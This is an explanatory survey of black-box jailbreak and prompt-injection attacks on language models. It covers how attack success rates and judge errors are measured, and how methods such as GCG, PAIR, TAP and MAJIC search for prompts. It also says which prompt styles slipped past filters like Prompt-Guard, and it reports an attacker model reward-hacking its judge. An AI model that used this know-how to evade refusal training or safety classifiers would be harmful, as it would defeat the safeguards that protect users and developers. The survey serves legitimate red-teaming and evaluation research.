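# The limits of black-box attacks on language models: search cost and adaptive adversaries

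## What is a black-box attack, and how is its success measured?

A black-box attack on a language model is an attempt to make the model break its developer's rules by sending it prompts and reading its replies, without access to its internals. Researchers and AI companies run such attacks to estimate how safe a model is. The estimate depends on the attacker's skill as much as on the model. When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may have been weak, and the reported number is the same in both cases.

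The rules come largely from training. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast sample of the internet, and picks up some abilities its developer does not want it to use. The developer then trains it further on example answers people have written and on people's comparisons of its replies, partly so that it declines harmful requests. This refusal training reduces harmful output but does not necessarily remove the ability behind it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attackers who try to recover what the training suppressed.

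In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in data that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The user is usually the victim. For example, the hidden text may tell an AI agent to forward or delete private files. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw that NIST compares to the one behind decades of attacks on databases. Jailbreaks and prompt injections both target the model together with any filters around it.

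### Three levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers by what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker with output scores can send any input and see both the text and the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens (words or pieces of words). At the strictest level, the attacker sees only the final text.

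Output scores show an attacker which failed prompts came close to working. Two prompts may produce identical refusals even though one refusal was 60% likely and the other was almost certain. An attacker who sees only the text has to guess which prompt is worth refining. A filter makes guessing harder because it may replace the model's answer with a stock refusal, hiding what the model would have written.

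Users of the leading commercial models mostly see only the final text. The companies keep the weights private, and output scores have become scarce. According to a contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, none of the company's "reasoning" models has returned scores since o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces the error message that customers get when they request scores. GPT-4.1 nano, an older model without reasoning, did return scores for up to 20 candidate tokens at a time, as a user showed in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. These are customers' reports about one company, so other companies may differ. Anyone can run white-box attacks on models with downloadable weights.

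### Attack success rate

Testers start from a fixed list of harmful requests, which they call behaviours. HarmBench is a widely used list whose test set holds 400 requests, covering misuse such as weapons and phishing emails. JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours in ten categories. AgentDojo tests prompt injection: an AI agent with tools carries out a user's task, in settings such as office work or travel, while the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) is then

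$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{behaviours for which the attack obtained a harmful reply}}{\text{behaviours tested}}$$

The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. ASR is actually the share of goals the attacker achieves. An attacker who fails 99 times on a behaviour and succeeds on the hundredth try has succeeded on that behaviour, so an ASR means little unless we know how many tries the attacker had.

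Suppose that each attempt at behaviour *b* succeeds with probability $p_b$, independently of the others. With *B* behaviours and *N* attempts at each, the expected ASR within *N* attempts is

$$\text{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[1-(1-p_b)^N\right]$$

With *N* = 1, the best-of-*N* success rate is the average success rate over attempts. Suppose an attacker tries to elicit the same 100 behaviours from two models. On model A, attempts succeed 2% of the time for every behaviour. On model B, they always succeed for two behaviours and never for the other 98. The average success rate is 2% on both models, but after 100 attempts per behaviour, the attacker has elicited about 87 behaviours from model A (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87) and only two from model B. A developer who wants to know what a persistent attacker will eventually get therefore needs the best-of-*N* rate, because it can't be calculated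 from the average alone.

Real defences show the same gap. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences on the same model, with 100 attempts at each of 100 behaviours. The first stopped 99.8% of single attempts and the second 95.6%, yet the attacker obtained 12 behaviours against the first and 10 against the second. Those counts are too close to rank the defences, but they show that the first was not about twenty times safer, as its single-attempt average would suggest. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one that was weaker on a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts.

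Published comparisons sometimes mix the two measures. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method, which varies a model's sampling settings, against 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known white-box attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had 392 replies per request to choose from (49 settings, eight replies each), while GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The same researchers also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each with increased sampling randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. Most of the elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored below 60% on that model, although with a somewhat different judge. Before crediting an attack for its best-of-*N* success rate, researchers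 should check that the attack beats simply repeating the unaltered request.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are separate. Zhang and colleagues found that they had broken this assumption. One of their attacks sent the same prompt every time to a model whose randomness they had switched off, so a hundred tries amounted to one. They turned the randomness on and reran everything, and they recommend routinely counting the distinct replies per behaviour.

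### Static, adapting and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a set of prompts written in advance and never changed in response to the target. It takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat, but its weakness as a test is that a developer can train a model against it. Random resampling is close to static. The prompts vary, but the replies don't influence the next prompt, except that a success ends the search.

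An adapting attack is a general method that adjusts itself based on the target's replies. The term comes from *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, June 2026). The paper's own example, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains an attacker model, a language model that writes attack prompts, on the scores of earlier prompts.

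In an adaptive attack, a person studies a particular defence and designs or tunes the attack against it. For one such attack, Nasr and colleagues wrote a separate scoring rule for each defence and gave the attacker model the methods section of the paper that introduced that defence. Their adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

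The two groups disagree about what a fair test requires. Nasr and colleagues hold that there is little evidence a defence works until someone has tried hard to break that particular defence. Limbach and colleagues reply, in effect, that such work takes too much labour to repeat for every model, and that a standard test has to run unchanged on all of them. Both points are fair, but when a standard test fails to break a defence, we still don't know whether a person who understood the defence would have broken it.

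### What an attack costs

The number of attempts is only one of an attacker's expenses.

| Cost | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries | Every prompt that the attacker sends to the target | Zhang and colleagues sent 10,000 for each pairing of an attack with a defended model |
| Attacker-model calls | Writing and revising prompts by machine | Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five rounds per test case, or 160 prompts |
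| Judge calls | Scoring the replies | Limbach and colleagues found one judge about three times as expensive as the one they chose |
| Training | Updating an attacker model's weights | IHO pays this once and can reuse the result on new behaviours |
| Human labour | Inventing prompts, building the pipeline, checking results | Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes to a field of more than 500 people |
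| Time | Waiting for replies and training runs | Random attempts can run side by side; an adapting attack must wait for its feedback |

An attacker can often reduce one of these by using more of another. Practising on a substitute model saves target queries but takes computing time, and an attacker model saves labour but must first be trained. Comparing methods on target queries alone can therefore make a method look more efficient than it is if much of its work was done beforehand.

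Some researchers deliberately leave out how much computation an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, and they do not regard a defence as real protection if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That is the right standard for a claim of security, but for most questions about misuse we would also like to know who has the resources to carry out the attack.

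### How judges err

Someone has to decide whether each reply is harmful, and with thousands of replies that someone is usually another language model. Such a judge can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. Chouldechova and colleagues show what this does to a single-attempt ASR. Write α for the true rate, TPR for the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Then, on average,

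$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

A judge can make one of two equally unsafe models look clearly safer, even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose the true ASR is 0.5 for each model and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 90% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured ASR is 0.60. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured ASR is 0.46. Something similar has happened in practice. Claude 2.1 had a way of answering safely that two judges in an earlier study often mistook for compliance, an error they rarely made on other models.

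The measured success rate also depends a good deal on what counts as a success. Many judges return a score between 0 and 1, and the tester picks a threshold. When Limbach and colleagues tested random resampling against one hardened model, the ASR within 512 attempts was 0.55 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05 at a threshold of 0.8. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an attack succeeded on 67 of 100 behaviours, but on only 24 when a success had to contain specifics that someone could use. Some test requests also don't clearly ask for anything forbidden. Among ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in a published test set, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly harmless.

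Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) made the largest check of judges against people in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 of HarmBench's requests, and collected 6,642 human labels on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The labellers rated the model's willingness, not its competence, so a label of 3 or more counted as harmful even if the content would not have worked. The researchers then tested four established judges on a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's own judge was right on 45% of one model's replies to undisguised requests, and on 58% of another's. Moving the threshold did not help. Polling several judges did not help either, because they tended to make the same mistakes, and on some behaviours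 they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

"Near chance" describes only the replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Schwinn and colleagues showed people just these replies to save labour, which left out the easy cases, above all the flat refusals that make up most of what a target produces. The result means that once one judge has flagged a reply, the others add little information about whether the flag is right, not that judges are wrong about half of all replies. This is still a problem, because flagged replies are the ones counted in an ASR. The design also leaves open how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

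False alarms inflate the measured ASR much more when an attack makes repeated attempts. If a model never produces anything harmful but a judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies, and the errors are independent, the measured ASR is 63% within 100 attempts and over 99% within 512. Limbach and colleagues point out that the measured ASR approaches 100% as attempts grow, regardless of how effective the attack is. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, best-of-*N* sampling had the highest ASR of all the attacks before correction and the lowest after it.

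Schwinn and colleagues corrected the attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. This probably understates the success of an attack that collects many flagged replies per behaviour. If precision is 30%, a single flag is weak evidence, but if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five flags is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend gathering several flagged replies before declaring a success, and Limbach and colleagues include the number of flags in their correction.

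That later correction comes from a human check of IHO and two rival attacks. One author, who could not see which attack or defence had produced a reply, labelled up to 100 flagged replies for each pairing. The largest error was for an untrained attack on a hardened model, where the ASR was 0.367 according to the judge but 0.117 according to the human labels. This is the basis for the paper's statement that judges can overestimate ASR "by up to 213%". The figure rests on 65 replies, one annotator, one attack and one target, and the judge had been chosen for its low rate of false alarms and used at a strict threshold of 0.8. It would be misleading to treat the figure as a typical error, but it is more useful as a warning about hardened models, where real successes are few and false alarms can easily outnumber them.

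### When the attack learns from the judge

Many attacks use the judge's score to choose what to try next, and some train an attacker model on it. The score can then rise because the replies are more harmful or because the judge misreads them, and the training rewards both equally. Machine-learning researchers call the second outcome reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues saw it when their attacker had to make a model output a chosen phrase. The attacker found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which got a high score but gave no information about the defence. The researchers then checked all their successful attacks by hand.

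Schwinn and colleagues looked for the same effect in several attacks and found that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the optimisation went on. People rated only flagged replies, so the attacks may still have been producing more of them, but those replies were not becoming more harmful.

Judge errors are a particular risk for IHO because it trains on thousands of scored replies in every cycle, so any blind spot in the judge could grow from one cycle to the next. Before choosing StrongREJECT, Limbach and colleagues rejected one judge that counted empty replies as successes and two that gave high scores to gibberish. They later rescored the results with HarmBench's judge, which was not used in training. On unseen behaviours, the trained attacker still matched or beat its untrained starting point on all eight targets, so the improvement was not purely a result of errors by the first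 judge. The size of the improvement varied more between judges. On one hardened model, training raised the ASR by 47 points under StrongREJECT and by 10 under HarmBench's judge; on another, the gains were 30 and 25 points. Part of the larger gap may come from false alarms by HarmBench's judge, which gave the untrained attack a much higher score than StrongREJECT did. Comparing two judges that share blind spots cannot settle this, so the human labels are stronger evidence. After correction with those labels, IHO still outperformed the untrained attack, but with lower success rates than the judge's scores had indicated.

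## How do the established attack methods choose their prompts?

Some attack methods choose prompts without using the target's replies, while others pass each reply to an attacker model and ask it for a better prompt. The best-known methods date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers still run them as baselines against newer models, so there is now a fair amount of evidence on how well they work on those models.

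### Hand-written templates

A template is a block of text, typically a fictional scenario or a set of invented rules, with a gap for the harmful request. People write templates by trial and error and share them online. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) describes one collection of 15,140 prompts that contained 1,405 jailbreaks. The attacker pastes a request into the gap and sends the result, so each template takes one query per request. The attacker does not revise the wording in response to the target's reply.

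*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested ten popular templates from a sharing site. The average template worked on 56% of behaviours against Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model, on 20% against GPT-3.5 and on 3% against GPT-4. An attacker who tried all ten on each behaviour would probably have done better against these three models. None of the templates worked against Llama 2 or two Claude models.

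The main weakness of templates, as of other static attacks, is that a developer can train a model against them. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 17 attacks on nine models, found signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered every plain request in the adult-content category but refused them all when they were wrapped in any of three popular templates. Yet one of those templates worked on every request to DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the comparison. Wu and colleagues also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo to hand-written prompts. Old templates can evidently keep working on new models if the developer has not trained against them.

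### Prompts optimised on an open model

GCG replaces the human writer with a search. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request as it was and added a suffix of 20 tokens, which usually reads as gibberish. The search tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^{*}\mid x)$$

where *x* is the request with its suffix and *y*\* is an opening line in which the model agrees to help. The loss is low when the model is likely to begin by agreeing, and a model that has begun that way usually goes on to answer. Each round of the search has four steps:

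1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each suffix token. This gives a rough estimate of how much every possible replacement would lower the loss.
2. List the 256 most promising replacements for each position.
3. Draw 512 single-token changes at random from those lists and compute the true loss for each.
4. Keep the change with the lowest loss.

Over 500 rounds, the search evaluates 256,000 candidates, all on the attacker's own copy of an open model, because the attacker cannot get gradients from a closed one. To attack a closed model, Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix for 25 behaviours at once on two sizes of Vicuna, and in another run they added two more open models. They then attached the finished suffix to new requests. The search does not use the closed model's replies, and testing each suffix takes one query per behaviour.

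Optimising one suffix for many requests can also make it more effective. On Llama 2 7B, suffixes each optimised for a single behaviour succeeded 56% of the time. A single suffix optimised for 25 behaviours succeeded on 84% of 100 behaviours not used in the search.

The suffixes transferred unevenly to closed models. The best single suffix worked on 47.4% of 388 behaviours against GPT-3.5 and on 34.5% against GPT-4, which complied with 8.0% of the plain requests. When Zou and colleagues tried up to four suffixes per behaviour and counted any success, the rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. They suggest that GPT models were easier to attack because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, attacks should transfer less well from open models that are less like the target.

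Searching for longer does not always help. In one run, success against closed models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models was still going down. The suffix had started to overfit to the open models used to optimise it. An attacker who ignores the target's replies cannot tell when this happens.

GCG has become less effective against closed models. *MAJIC* (Qi, Shao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports that GCG suffixes transferred to newer models succeeded on 21.5% of HarmBench behaviours against GPT-4o and on none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The suffixes are also easy to filter because they are gibberish, to which a language model assigns very low probability. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, a filter based on perplexity, a measure of this improbability, cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9%.

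Even with full access to the target, GCG mostly fails against hardened models. Limbach and colleagues ran it directly on the models' weights, and it succeeded on 85% of behaviours against Qwen2.5 7B but on 0%, 2% and 10% against three models with extra training against attacks. Researchers still use GCG as a reference point. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) uses the standard version as its baseline for testing whether the tokens work better elsewhere in the prompt. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls GCG highly effective but "computationally extremely expensive".

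### Attackers trained once and reused

GCG repeats its whole search for each new suffix. Two methods from 2024 do the heavy computation in advance by training a language model to write suffixes. Liao and Sun trained AmpleGCG on suffixes that GCG had already found. Paulus and colleagues built AdvPrompter, which also writes a suffix for any request it is given. In both cases, the attacker trains the model against open models, gives it a new request, samples some suffixes and sends them to the target. The attacker sets the number of queries by choosing how many suffixes to sample.

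Reusing the trained model keeps the compute per prompt low, but the model gets no information from the target it is attacking. If its suffixes don't work on that target, further samples mostly fail in the same way because they come from the same distribution. Limbach and colleagues sampled 512 AmpleGCG suffixes per behaviour and succeeded on 23% of behaviours against Qwen2.5 7B, 2% against Llama 3 8B, and none against any hardened or filtered target. AmpleGCG was the weakest of the eight attacks they compared. They used a strict threshold for harm, but even at a looser one it reached only 10% on Llama 3 8B.

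In tests by Chu and colleagues, AdvPrompter had an average success rate of 34% on five open models, compared with 40% for the plain requests. On Llama 3.1, its suffixes helped with requests that the model would have refused, raising the success rate for physical harm from 0% to 33%. But they also spoiled requests that the model would have answered, lowering the rate for adult content from 100% to 10%. An attacker could avoid this second effect by sending the plain request first, which would take one extra query.

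### Token search that queries the target

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, noticed that only half of GCG needs an open model. Gradients produce the shortlist, but choosing the best candidate from it requires only the probability that the model assigns to the desired output. Some commercial APIs used to reveal that probability. The resulting method, Greedy Coordinate Query, works as follows:

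1. Keep a list of the 128 best prompts so far.
2. Take the best one and create 8,192 variants, each with one token changed.
3. Score all the variants on a small local model.
4. Send the 32 most promising to the target and record how probable each makes the desired output.
5. Add a variant to the list if it beats the worst prompt there, and repeat.

The prompt's length and the desired output stay fixed, and the only feedback is a single number per prompt.

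The new attack had a harder goal than an ordinary jailbreak, because the target had to output an exact harmful string. It succeeded on 39% of strings on Vicuna 7B, where GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna 13B never did. Against a text-completion version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it elicited 79.6% of 574 strings for at most ten cents each, and 86.0% for at most twenty. This run used nearly 400 times fewer queries than the 256,000 allowed on open models, which implies roughly 650 scored prompts per string.

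About a third of those successes needed no search. The starting prompt alone produced 28% of the strings, because the model tended to continue any repetition in its input. Nasr and colleagues had to remove the same echo effect from their results, and it is little evidence of whether a model would help with a harmful task. The success rate also fell sharply for strings longer than the 20-token prompt.

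The method depends on output scores, which became harder to get while Hayase and colleagues were working on it. OpenAI removed the direct way of scoring a chosen string around September 2023. The researchers then reconstructed the scores from other features of the API, until a change in March 2024 made that much more expensive. The leading commercial models now mostly return only text, so this form of token search can be used against few of them. Separate safety classifiers that return a score are still exposed to it, and Hayase and colleagues got past OpenAI's moderation classifier nearly every time.

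### An attacker model that rewrites its prompts

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) needs only the target's text. Chao and colleagues replaced the token search with a conversation between two language models:

1. The attacker model receives the goal and writes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. A judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak.
4. If it does not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, explains what might improve the prompt, and writes another.

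The attacker model's input includes the whole conversation history, but the target receives only the current prompt. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations, called streams, for up to three rounds each, so it sends at most 90 queries per behaviour. Each stream starts with one of three sets of instructions, which tell the attacker model to use role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. The instructions and the attacker model's weights stay fixed throughout the stream.

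PAIR succeeded on 88% of behaviours against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It did poorly against Llama 2 (4%) and the two Claude models (3% and 0%). The paper's title promises jailbreaks in twenty queries, and the average for GPT-4 was indeed 23.7. But that average covers only the behaviours on which PAIR succeeded. If *s* is the success rate and *q* the average number of queries per success, and every failure uses all 90 queries, then the real cost is

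$$\text{queries per behaviour obtained} = \frac{s\,q + 90\,(1-s)}{s}$$

This comes to about 22 queries for Vicuna, 120 for GPT-4 and 2,200 for Llama 2. An attacker who needs one particular behaviour may get it quickly or not at all. The larger figures are better for estimating how many queries it takes to attack a model across many behaviours.

Chao and colleagues compare PAIR's few dozen queries with 256,000 for GCG, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. The GCG figure counts evaluations on the attacker's own hardware and is the budget for a full run, whereas PAIR stops at its first success. PAIR is still much faster and cheaper. Against Vicuna, it took an average of 34 seconds and cost about three cents per behaviour, while GCG needed 1.8 hours on a data-centre GPU.

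It is less clear how much PAIR gains from reading the replies. Chao and colleagues found that jailbreaks were most likely to come in the first or second round of a stream, and the first prompt in a stream has no feedback to use. Beyond 50 rounds performance got worse, because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. They therefore chose many short streams over a few long ones. However, they measured this on Vicuna, where most behaviours were easy to obtain, and refinement might matter more on a harder target.

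PAIR's success rate depends partly on the attacker model. PAIR obtained 88% of behaviours from Vicuna when the attacker was Mixtral, an open model, but 69% when it was GPT-3.5. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training interfered with the task. An old result may therefore understate what the same loop would achieve with a better attacker.

Later success rates are much lower, mostly because the targets are harder to attack. Qi and colleagues report 32.7% for PAIR on GPT-4o and 2.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Limbach and colleagues report 60% on Qwen2.5 7B, 19% on Llama 3 8B and between 0% and 7% on the three hardened models. The cost calculation by Limbach and colleagues assumes an attacker model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

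### The same idea as a pruned tree

Mehrotra and colleagues published Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) in 2023. In PAIR, a stream that starts badly continues until its rounds run out. TAP instead has the attacker model write several variations of each prompt as branches of a tree. An evaluator model removes variations that have drifted from the goal before they use up a query. The target answers the rest, a judge scores the answers, and only the highest-scoring prompts produce the next set of branches. TAP uses the replies both to rewrite prompts and to decide which branches to continue. The attacker and evaluator models stay fixed.

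TAP's reported success rates vary widely. Wu and colleagues cite up to 94% on GPT-4o with 30 queries, but Qi and colleagues measured 35.5% on the same model with an average of 59.5 queries. Differences in the requests, judge and attacker model could explain much of this gap. When the same researchers ran both methods, TAP's lead over PAIR was smaller than that. Chu and colleagues report 65% for TAP and 64% for PAIR across nine models. Qi and colleagues found that on GPT-4o, TAP was slightly more successful than PAIR but used slightly more queries. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, TAP succeeded more often, at 56.7% against 44.2%, and used fewer queries.

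### Do automated methods stick to one strategy?

Qi and colleagues argue that most automated attacks use a single strategy in each attempt. Some methods apply a predefined trick, such as a cipher or a persuasion technique. Others, which they say include PAIR and TAP, choose a strategy and then refine it. If the target resists that strategy, further refinement is wasted. Their method, MAJIC, switches between several kinds of disguise during one attack.

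PAIR and TAP respond to the target by using each refusal to write a new prompt. An attack can respond by changing the wording of a prompt, the strategy behind the wording, or the attacker model that produces both.

| Method | What guides the next prompt | Wording | Strategy | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | Nothing | Fixed | Fixed | None |
| Transferred GCG suffix | Gradients from open models | Fixed once the search ends | Fixed | None |
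| AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter | Earlier training on open models | Varies, but not in response to the target | Fixed | Fixed after training |
| Token search | The target's output scores | Changes | Fixed | None |
| PAIR | The target's replies and the judge's verdicts | Changes | One of three, fixed within each stream | Fixed |
| TAP | Replies, and scores that compare branches | Changes | No planned switch, but pruning favours what scores well | Fixed |

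By this test, the criticism of PAIR is right about a single stream but overstated for a complete attack, which tries three strategies in parallel. PAIR's main limitation is that it does not shift its effort towards the strategy that works. When Chao and colleagues tested the strategies separately on Vicuna, role-play found 82 jailbreaks, compared with 88 for the three together. PAIR still uses all three because its streams do not share results. The attacker model also loses what it learned when a conversation ends, so it cannot apply it to the next behaviour.

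That result also weakens the case for switching strategies, at least on easy targets, because switching can add little if role-play alone finds nearly everything. Switching may help more against better-defended models, and Qi and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. On GPT-4o, they applied their disguises in random order and succeeded on 65.2% of behaviours, compared with 32.7% for PAIR. A fixed order reached 68.5%, and an order that MAJIC adjusted as it went reached 95.7%. However, the random-order attack both switches strategies and has better ones to choose from than PAIR, and either could explain its higher success rate. All three versions switch, so the experiment doesn't show how well the best single disguise would have done with patient refinement. The gap between the fixed and adjusted orders is clearer evidence, but only about how to choose the next strategy, not whether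 to switch.

Limbach and colleagues make the related complaint that PAIR and TAP hold the attacker model fixed and vary only its prompts. This is true, but one of their comparisons is unfair to PAIR. To give every attack the same budget of 512 attempts, they ran a version of PAIR with 512 streams of one round each, so the attacker model never saw a reply from the target. This version obtained 83% of behaviours from Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 60% for the standard version, which used 90 queries. This again suggests that PAIR gets much of its success from sampling many different prompts, but it doesn't show how well PAIR would have done with 512 queries and full use of the replies.

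### Which prompts get past filters?

Whether a method uses feedback matters less against filters than whether its prompts look alike. Chu and colleagues put 16 of their attacks through eight defences, among them perplexity filters and classifiers that look for harmful or manipulative text. These are average success rates for seven of the attacks, first with no added defence and then with all eight together:

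| Attack | Starts from a human template? | No added defence | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular template | It is one | 62% | 0% |
| LAA, a random search that begins with a template | Yes | 87% | 0% |
| GCG | No | 57% | 2% |
| AdvPrompter | No | 34% | 4% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 16% |
| TAP | No | 65% | 19% |
| DrAttack, which disguises the request by rewording it | No | 63% | 36% |

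LAA, the strongest attack on undefended models, failed against the full set of defences. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, stopped it without help from the other defences, and also stopped nearly every other attack that began with a human template. Chu and colleagues explain that these attacks start from a limited stock of text, so their prompts share patterns that ordinary messages lack. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt in normal prose for each request, which gives a classifier less to recognise, and Prompt-Guard reduced PAIR's success rate only from 64% to 56%.

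In Chu and colleagues' tests, the attacks that held up were those that produced varied, natural-looking text. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that feedback-based attacks are more robust. GCG, which they class as feedback-based because it follows gradients, fell to 2%, while DrAttack, which they don't class as feedback-based, held up best. Feedback may help an attack find varied, natural-looking text, but it didn't help GCG, whose objective doesn't reward readable suffixes.

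The averages in this comparison are less reliable than the drops. GCG and AdvPrompter could run only on the five open models, whereas the other attacks ran on all nine. On those five, GCG's average was slightly higher than PAIR's, at 57% against 53%. The models also refused some kinds of test request far more often than others. Without any attack, they complied with 42% of the requests overall, including 94% of those in a category about failing to disclose the use of AI. Only 3% of plain requests about illegal activities succeeded, so that category is a better measure of jailbreaking. The attacks averaged 42% on it.

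PAIR's advantage has shrunk against newer filters. When Limbach and colleagues protected Qwen2.5 7B with one detector, standard PAIR's success rate dropped from 60% to 8%. The detector checked the target's replies as well as the prompts, so it could catch a harmful reply even when the prompt was worded naturally.

### Six criteria for a standard attack

Each of these methods gives up something that a tester would want. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* turns the complaint into six criteria, most of which appear in its title:

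- **Access:** how much the attacker must know about the target. The ideal attack needs only the target's text.
- **Transfer:** whether an attack developed on one model works on others, and whether it works for behaviours that it has not met before.
- **Adaptability:** whether the attack uses signals from the target to adjust itself, including when the target is a model surrounded by filters.
- **Applicability:** how much manual work and engineering the attack requires, and how many queries it sends, since a large number may attract the defender's attention.
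- **Efficiency:** the total cost in computing and API fees, including any training, sampling and judging.
- **Harmfulness:** whether the attack keeps finding more as the attacker spends more, and whether the replies are seriously harmful or barely past a refusal.

Limbach and colleagues conclude that no earlier method meets all six criteria. GCG does not meet the access criterion. AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter get no signal from the target, so they cannot adapt to it. PAIR needs only text and is simple to run, but it adapts little and needs many samples against strong defences. The attack by Nasr and colleagues rates highest for adaptability and harmfulness, but people have to redesign it for each defence, and other researchers cannot run it because the code is not public.

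The broad conclusion is believable because the main failures follow from how the methods work, but the detailed scores are less reliable. Limbach and colleagues were proposing a rival method, IHO, and drew up the criteria it was meant to satisfy. They acknowledge that the scoring is qualitative and "mostly for illustrative purposes", and that they had to guess some of the marks for Nasr and colleagues' attack. They are also inconsistent about PAIR, criticising it for depending on hand-written instructions but giving it full marks for applicability because it needs no manual work.

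Of all the scores, efficiency differs most from its definition. The definition covers every stage of an attack, but the score leaves out preparation, including GCG's long search and IHO's training. It averages an attack's rank on the number of samples needed to reach a 30% success rate and its rank on the computing needed to generate those samples. GCG ranks first on computing and IHO on samples, so they tie for first overall. The computing estimate also assumes that PAIR runs 75 iterations per prompt, although the tested version ran only one. Correcting this would reduce PAIR's estimate from nearly 400 times IHO's to about five times.

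## Why does exhaustive search cost so much, and what does random sampling save?

In principle, an attacker could try every possible prompt. The number of prompts rules this out even for short ones. GCG searches for suffixes of 20 tokens, and Vicuna and Llama 2 have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible suffixes is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$$

Sending all of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes would take more than 10⁷³ years at a billion queries a second. GCG's standard run tries 256,000 candidates, or about one in every 5 × 10⁸⁴. Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) calculate in *RL-JACK* that even a shorter prompt, with ten tokens from a vocabulary of 60,000, has 60,000¹⁰ possibilities, or about 6 × 10⁴⁷.

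These figures show why nobody enumerates prompts, but they don't measure how hard it is to find one that works, because an attacker needs only one success. If a share *p* of all prompts succeeds, random sampling takes 1/*p* attempts on average, however large the space is. The number of attempts therefore depends on how common working prompts are and how well the attacker can steer towards them. GCG often succeeds after trying a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes, which would be very unlikely if working suffixes were rare and the gradients gave no guidance.

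### Testing every known jailbreak

A more realistic exhaustive search uses jailbreaks that people have already published. Trying each of *n* jailbreaks on each of *T* requests takes *nT* queries. For about 100 jailbreaks and 1,000 requests, that is roughly 100,000 queries (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*).

Testing every combination of jailbreak, model and request is expensive but feasible for a well-funded tester. Shukla and colleagues evaluated 70 jailbreaks on 15 open models with 11,279 requests. That makes 11.8 million combinations, consistent with the roughly 12 million replies they report judging. They left commercial models out of their main experiments because of the cost.

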